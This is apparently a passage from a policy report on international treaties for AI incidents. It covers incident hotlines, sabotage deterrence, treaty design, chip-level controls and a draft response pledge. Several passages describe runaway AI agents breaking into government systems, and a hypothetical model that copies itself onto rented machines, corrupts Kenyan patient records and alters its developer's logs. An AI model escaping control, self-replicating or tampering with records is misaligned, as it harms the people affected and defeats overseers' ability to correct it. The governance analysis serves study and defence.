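| Admits an accident after the damage, though states often hide accidents | 50% | 100% | 18% |
| Admits an accident after the damage, and states always report accidents | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Warns before any damage | 50% | 5% | 1% |

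A message claiming that an incident was an accident makes China more suspicious, because an attacker would be keener to send it than a government embarrassed by a real accident. An early warning is much more reassuring, since an attacker would rarely give up the advantage of surprise. It may also help if the two governments regularly report minor incidents. Officials could then compare a dramatic message with many ordinary ones, and they would more readily believe a serious admission from a country that had always reported its small mistakes.

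Mistaking an AI incident for a deliberate attack could be extremely dangerous. Al-Sayed notes that some military computer networks support both nuclear and conventional forces, so a break-in by a runaway agent might look like preparation for a nuclear strike. American policy, as set out in 2022, leaves open a nuclear response to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks. In June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft flying towards the war zone were going to help an American ship that Israel had attacked by mistake. A similar message about an AI agent might stop a rival from assuming the worst. But unlike Johnson, who knew where his aircraft were going, a president might not know what a runaway agent would do next.

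### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead a government about its rival without escaping or attacking anything. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command, which runs America's special forces, used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN revealed the episode, and Biddle (2026) treats it as a near miss in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept.

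His headline may overstate the danger. Boarding a merchant ship would have been a serious provocation, but China would have had many ways to respond short of war. American intelligence has also been wrong about Chinese ships without using AI. In 1993 the United States accused a freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China still resents the incident, but the slow negotiations gave both governments time to avoid a fight. The 2026 case is troubling because a machine's error led so quickly to military preparations.

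The agreement that Bessent described in November would not obviously have prevented this, because humans were involved throughout. An analyst asked for the report, and officers acted on it. Keeping people in charge of a decision helps only if they check the machine's output.

The two governments probably would not have used the incident channel either. The United States thought it had discovered something about China until someone found the error, and by then there was no emergency to report. A channel for questions might have been more useful, because the United States could have asked about the ship's cargo, as it did in 1993. But it might not have believed the answer, and it might have worried that asking would warn a smuggler. A channel that covers only incidents a government recognises as AI failures will miss cases in which AI has misled that government.

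### Threatening sabotage instead

Some researchers would rather rely on threats because they doubt that rivals can rely on promises at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

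Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one country came close to building AI far more capable than any human, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system and harm everyone. They would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through physical attacks on data centres. If every major power expects this, none should make a reckless attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the situation already resembles this and that governments should make it more stable. Governments could agree on what would provoke each kind of sabotage, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of their work to avoid false alarms.

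Unlike a pledge, the threat does not require states to trust each other's good intentions, but it may not be credible either. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have questioned the nuclear comparison. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first because of something its rival might soon achieve. A physical attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent, so a rival might doubt that anyone would order it.

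Another critic, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a government could miss a breakthrough that needed less computing power than expected, or could mistake ordinary research for a dangerous project and attack for no good reason. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A company with backup copies of its model might recover even faster.

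Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits. They suggest that states focus on preventing AI systems from doing AI research without people, since this could lead to sudden and uncontrollable progress. They also argue that a state that feared for its survival would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had written a theory about it, so planning for it is better than improvising. This reasonably explains why the threat exists, but it does not show that a frightened government would stop at the milder steps.

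MAIM mainly concerns what states build, not how they respond to incidents, and it could make the response harder. A home state that feared an attack on its data centres would have a reason to contain a runaway model quickly, but also a reason to hide it, since its rival could use an admission to justify an attack. Covert sabotage is meant to look like a technical fault, so if a Chinese training run failed or a model behaved strangely, engineers in Beijing would have to consider whether Americans had caused it. If Washington denied this, they could not tell from the message alone whether the denial was true.

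## Which treaty design would stand the best chance?

The record of past treaties supports a design with short deadlines for warnings, a minimum level of help that every member must give, and money that members pay in beforehand. It gives much less support to a strict duty to shut down a leading company's model, because the company's home state would probably refuse to sign such a treaty or find a reason not to apply the duty.

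### Easy promises and hard ones

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without the threat of punishment. By the 1990s some scholars had concluded that punishment mattered little and that most failures came from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may keep their promises because they promise little. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but may still play few wrong notes if it switches to easier pieces.

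They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent promise each other equal cuts, and if one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a number of periods. A threat to stop for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to stop forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The figures depend on invented payoffs, but the model supports the earlier point that prompt warnings are weak evidence that a government would order a costly shutdown.

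The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised were probably right to blame some failures on weak administration. Japan's poor warnings to its neighbours in 2011 and Australia's unread email look like examples, and a staffed contact point could fix such problems. But better administration would not stop a home state from protecting its leading company.

Military allies often limit what they promise. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) reports that 32 per cent of the alliances formed between 1815 and 2003 to coordinate against an adversary promised only consultation. Of the defence pacts, 45 per cent applied only in stated circumstances. In the treaty that created the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, the United States limited its duty to fight to cases of communist aggression, so that it would not have to help Pakistan in a war with India. Defence pacts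 among democracies were more likely to contain such limits, so if democracies have a good record of keeping their promises to each other, that may be partly because the promises are cautious.

### Escape clauses and short terms

An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation under stated conditions without leaving the treaty. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that governments unsure of their future interests are more willing to cooperate if an agreement has such a clause, provided that using it carries a penalty. Without one, they would use the clause whenever the obligation became inconvenient.

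Collecting the fee for using an escape clause may be difficult. The home state in the earlier example had 6 to gain by helping and 2 to lose by breaking its word, so it would help 30 per cent of the time if the cost of helping could be anything from 5 to 15. A fee of 5 would change nothing, because the state could refuse to pay and lose only 2. If it had instead paid a deposit of 5 in advance, which it would forfeit by refusing to help, it would lose 5 by using the escape clause and 7 by breaking its word. It would then help 60 per cent of the time, and its partners would keep the deposit the rest of the time. They would also seldom need a court to rule that the state had refused, because the state would lose 2 less by admitting it.

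Governments can also limit their risk by signing for a short term. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that states do this when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out, and AI is less predictable than most subjects. A short term also helps if a new government might not honour its predecessor's promise. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found that alliances were more likely to end early when a leader with different supporters took power in a non-democracy, but found no such effect in democracies.

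### How the treaties compare

The table covers the main arrangements for war, nuclear accidents, epidemics, oil shortages and naval incidents. The oil agreement appears twice, once for each of its systems.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Is help automatic? | Joint staff or stocks | Who decides | Exit | Under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–Czechoslovakia, 1925 | Precise | Yes | None | Each state | Tied to the Locarno agreements | France deserted its ally in 1938 |
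| Rio Treaty, 1947 | Fairly precise | Partly | Little | Two thirds of members | Two years' notice | No member fought for Argentina in 1982 |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Clear for invasion, vague for cyberattack | No | Large staff, some shared equipment | All members | One year's notice | All members helped in 2001 |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Vague | Talks only | None | Each state | No clause | Russia broke it, and others gave more than they had promised |
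| Nuclear notification, 1986 | Vague | Notice only | IAEA staff | State with the accident | One year's notice | Thin reports in 2011, none on the ruthenium |
| Nuclear assistance, 1986 | A request | No | IAEA staff | State asked to help | One year's notice | Quick help for Brazil in 1987 |
| Health regulations, 2005 | Decision chart | Notice only | WHO staff | Affected state, then the WHO | No clause for WHO members | Late reports, many travel bans |
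| EU civil protection, early 2020 | A request | No | Coordination centre, few medical stocks | Each state | By leaving the EU | No masks for Italy at first |
| Oil agreement, sharing rules of 1974 | Precise: a 7% loss | Yes, unless members block it | IEA staff, large stocks | IEA staff | One year's notice | Never used |
| Oil agreement, looser system | A serious disruption | Members choose the means | IEA staff, large stocks | Governing board | One year's notice | Used six times |
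| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Precise rules | Restraint, not help | Naval attachés, yearly meetings | Each navy | Three-year terms, six months' notice | Fewer dangerous encounters |

Eleven rows are too few to show how much each feature matters. Even if each of the five columns between the first and the last had only two possible entries, there would be 32 combinations. The crises also differed greatly in danger, and governments chose the designs partly based on how much they trusted one another.

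Even a small sample can rule out some simple beliefs about treaty design. Strict wording is neither sufficient, as the case of Czechoslovakia showed, nor necessary, as NATO showed. Large joint stocks are not always necessary either, because Brazil got help without them. Exit terms mattered less than might be expected, because governments that did not want to help in these crises stayed out without withdrawing from the treaty.

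The oil agreement is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same organisation, with much the same members, had both an automatic and a discretionary system and used only the discretionary one. But the members' oil stocks also grew over the years, which made each release easier, so the change of system may not fully explain the releases.

Larger samples cast some doubt on the value of joint organisation. In *Alliance Institutionalization and Alliance Performance*, Leeds and Anac (2005) studied alliances formed between 1815 and 1989 and found no evidence that members were more likely to keep their promises in war if they had coordinated their armed forces more closely in peacetime or had a more formal agreement.

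One possible reason is that states build stronger institutions when they distrust a partner. The political scientist Michaela Mattes found that pairs of states with similar power were more likely to add burdensome safeguards to an alliance when one of them had broken promises before. If doubtful partners get the most safeguards, the safeguards will look less effective than they are. The pattern may be more complicated, because Leppo's *Abandonment and Entrapment Within Military Alliances* found that the relationship between a state's reliability and the strength of the joint institutions was not linear in bilateral defence pacts since the Second World War.

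It also matters whether the institution reduces the sacrifice members make when they help each other. An oil stock removes much of the sacrifice involved in sharing oil, whereas a joint military staff makes fighting more effective but does not stop soldiers dying. AI negotiators should therefore spend less on a large secretariat than on backup computing and other things that make helping less of a sacrifice.

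### A draft treaty with deadlines and air strikes

Several researchers have proposed designs specifically for AI. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at all intellectual tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. The treaty mainly aims at prevention, but it also contains useful rules for emergencies.

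A member with a concern about another would notify it directly. The other would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. A member could also ask for an inspection, and inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours of approval.

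If a member had credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, these would be a last resort after sanctions and similar measures. The member would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

This treaty would be more credible than most because the United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check compliance, so neither would have to trust the other's reports. Both would also sign only if they already feared superintelligence, which would give them a strong reason to comply. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

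The council that governs the treaty could easily deadlock. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could approve inspections only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The same council would review military strikes afterwards. If China bombed an American data centre, the two governments would presumably have to agree on whether the attack was justified, and the promise not to retaliate would then be hard to believe. A more modest pledge could use the treaty's deadlines without including the strikes.

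### Agreements that wait for a crisis

In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting modular agreements before a crisis. Governments would settle the scope, main duties and technical language in advance, then choose the parts that suited the emergency. The paper cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of certain powerful greenhouse gases, as a precedent. American officials had a full draft of the amendment ready years before other governments were willing to agree.

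A draft treaty would save time but bind no one. Its credibility would depend on a crisis to raise the benefit of acting and weaken domestic opposition, so it would help more with the second serious incident than the first. The proposal also lets governments postpone decisions on enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, which are the hardest to agree on. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement ran into this difficulty and left the exchange of pathogen samples to a later annex.

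Some crises could also leave the draft unused. Wilkinson and colleagues think lasting agreements are most likely when a crisis has a clear cause and harms all the major powers alike. They consider COVID-19 a warning, because governments disputed its origin and blamed one another. An AI incident that damaged only one country, or that looked like an attack, might divide governments in the same way.

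### AI agents that obey treaties

Another proposal would take some decisions away from officials. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. A government that used such agents for much of its work would find it harder to break its commitments secretly. For example, the agents might refuse an order to hide a report from a partner. The article suggests that the idea could eventually extend to promises of mutual defence.

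This would make it harder for a government to back out, but it could often still do so by replacing the agent with one that had no such limits, or by asking a human official to do the job. Partners would therefore need proof of which agents the government was using, and for which tasks. The treaty would also need clear terms, because an agent would have as much trouble as a lawyer deciding whether harm was "significant".

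The larger difficulty is that the article covers agents that states deploy and sets aside private companies' agents, which caused the incidents of 2026. Partners also could not rely on a model that had escaped its developer's control to keep following a treaty. The method seems better suited to routine duties during the response. For example, a government could use an agent to forward every qualifying company report to its partners unless a minister openly intervened.

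### Chips that enforce the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to advanced AI chips. In one version, the processor only proves to other countries what the chip has been doing. In the other, it blocks computations that break agreed rules, and changing those rules requires signatures from all or most members.

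They use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep such an agreement. Let the value of continued cooperation be 1, and let v be the value of winning an AI race. If someone restarts the race, d is the chance of a catastrophe and w is the chance that the first to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

v × (1 − d) × w < 1

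With v = 1.5 and d = 10 per cent, cooperation is stable as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If v rises to 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the model probably makes cooperation look somewhat too stable, because most governments would rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe.

The researchers think chips that only reveal violations would probably be safer than chips that block them. If one country secretly found a way to unlock chips that block violations, its rival would still be bound by the rules and might fall far behind. With chips that only reveal violations, the rival could respond as soon as it detected the cheating.

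The most useful chip design for a joint response would require a regularly renewed licence from the government of the country where the chip operates. Officials could then stop particular machines by letting their licences lapse, without the data centre owner's help. Those governments could also use this power to punish critics or extort customers, so other members might object.

Physical security would be hard to guarantee. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on about one finished chip in a thousand. This would give only a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered chips, and a single compromised chip might be enough to steal a model. Older chips would remain in use for years and consumer chips would probably be exempt, so an escaped model might still be able to run on them.

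### A modest pledge, clause by clause

None of these proposals is ready to govern the response to the next incident, but a simpler pledge could be. Suppose the United States, Australia, Kenya and a dozen other countries signed one with the following terms.

**Notice.** Developers tell their government about an incident within 48 hours of discovering it, and the government tells affected members within another 24 hours. If the system is still active outside its developer's control, the two steps together must take at most 12 hours. Near misses must also be reported if the answer is yes to at least two of the four questions in the test adapted from the health regulations. Every government staffs a contact point day and night, and a sender that gets no acknowledgement within two hours must telephone. Members can also ask one another questions, under Scher and colleagues' deadlines of 36 hours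 to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it.

**Consultation.** Any affected member can call a meeting within 48 hours, or within 12 if the system is still active. The home state must bring the developer's engineers. Members do not have to agree on anything. Britain and France made a similar promise to consult each other in 1912. Chiba and colleagues write that the text made clear that neither had to fight for the other, but that their military staffs went on making joint plans.

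Members choose what help to give from a list, but each has a minimum duty that depends on its role. The home state must preserve the logs and share the details that others need to recognise the system. If a member other than the victim confirms the evidence, the home state must also impose a 48-hour suspension on the account or function doing the damage. States with data centres must search them for copies of the system and isolate any they find. Other members must fix the flaw in their own essential services and offer either engineers or money.

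A full shutdown stays optional, because making it compulsory would drive away the countries whose help matters most. Under the pledge's escape clause, a home state can refuse a shutdown, but it must give all members its reasons in writing within 24 hours and forfeit its deposit.

Under this design, each contact point gets an unannounced test message twice a year, at least once at night. Once a year, members hide a harmless marked program on rented machines and time how long each country takes to find it. Leeds and Anac's results give reason to doubt that such exercises would make a reluctant government willing to respond.

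Members pay into a **prepaid fund** in proportion to their computing power, up to a cap. The fund covers victims' urgent expenses and part of the income that a company loses during a suspension, and it can reclaim the money from a company at fault. The home state's contribution serves as its deposit. If helping would leave the home state 2 units worse off than refusing, the fund could close the gap by covering 1 unit of the state's losses and putting 1 unit of its deposit at risk.

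The fund would have to be fairly large. A company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so $1 billion would cover half its lost sales for about two weeks. That sum is more than six times the nuclear convention's pool, and the estimate excludes future sales lost when customers leave for good.

**Safety conditions.** Inspectors visit every two years to check that home states and user states meet the standards suggested earlier, such as testing by developers and backups for essential services. A state that fails an inspection loses payments from the fund and access to joint tools, but its people still get help in an emergency.

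**Renewal and exit.** The pledge lasts three years and renews automatically, like the Incidents at Sea agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits AI development, based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. Only 28 per cent of the 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Allison Nau had a notice period of four months or less. Scher and colleagues prefer 12 months and would require a departing state to give up its advanced chips, though it might well refuse. Six months is enough for a response pledge, as long as a departing state must still meet its duties in any incident that began before it left.

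Downs and colleagues would probably call most of this shallow, with some justification. But members could deepen it at each renewal, for example by extending the compulsory suspension from two days to a week. They would also need a larger deposit, because members would be more tempted to refuse a longer suspension. Rivals could join only the clauses on notice and questions, as in Wilkinson and colleagues' modular agreements.

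### Could governments make companies comply?

To back its pledge, each member would need domestic laws that let it obtain reports from companies and suspend their models. Existing emergency powers are poorly suited to this.

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days at most. But the emergency has to threaten serious damage in the United Kingdom or to its security. If a British AI model were harming only hospitals in Kenya, ministers would struggle to use the act. This is probably the most important legal gap for a pledge, because the pledge matters most when the victims are foreigners.

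The American president's legal authority is also uncertain. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president who ordered a company to suspend a model for a foreign partner's benefit could expect a lawsuit. If a judge blocked the suspension for a week, the United States would break its promise even though the president wanted to keep it.

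The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers concern the European market, so they would not stop an American company from running the same model elsewhere. The Chinese government has wide powers over its companies, and its treaty partners would mainly doubt its willingness to use them.

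Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions legislators set in advance. Officials could demand data quickly and impose temporary limits on a system, subject to court review. For these powers to support a pledge between states, legislators would need to include a partner state's emergency among those conditions. They would also have to permit the sharing of logs that contain customers' messages, which privacy law may otherwise prevent, and protect companies from customers' claims when they obey an order.

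A government with a clear legal power to act may still not use it promptly. American aviation officials can ground an unsafe aircraft immediately. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second crash of that model in five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators did so on 12 March. The United States, Boeing's home state, waited until 13 March. Other countries could protect their own airspace in the meantime, but they would have no such remedy against an AI system attacking them from American servers.

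### The Medicare portal and a worse emergency

If the pledge and the laws behind it had existed in 2026, Australia would have learned of the Medicare break-in by 15 August, the same date as under the simpler notification promise discussed earlier. OpenAI's engineers could have briefed officials by 17 August, 36 days before the company did.

OpenAI would also have had to apply the governments' disclosure standard instead of its own, so it might have reported the agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare as well. The telephone rule would have prevented a warning from sitting unread for 36 hours.

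The clause on questions would have helped less than it first appears. Australia could have asked in July whether OpenAI's models had entered its systems, but the company could not have searched billions of runs in five days and, if honest, would have answered that it did not know yet. The fund would have paid for little more than repairs to the portal.

Suppose a research model at an American company copies itself onto rented machines in ten member countries on a Friday night, then starts corrupting patient records in Kenya. Kenya's contact point calls Washington. Within 12 hours, officials from the affected countries are meeting with the developer's engineers, whereas without a pledge Kenya might have spent the weekend trying to find out whom to call.

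Suspending the company's public products would not stop the escaped copies. Members would need a way to recognise the model, and every country with a copy would have to find it. If each of the ten countries had an independent 90 per cent chance of clearing its data centres in the first day, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only 35 per cent. If each had a 99 per cent chance, it would be 90 per cent. The yearly search exercise might therefore matter more in this kind of emergency than any promise by the home state to shut down a product.

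The pledge could still fail if American officials withheld some of the details Kenya needed to recognise the model, for fear of helping a competitor copy it. They would share more if American hospitals were also in danger. The company's own records might also be unreliable if the model had altered them before it left.

A copy in a country outside the pledge would be harder to reach. If one were running in China, the United States could send a warning through the new incident channel. China would probably want to remove the program, but it might keep a copy to study.
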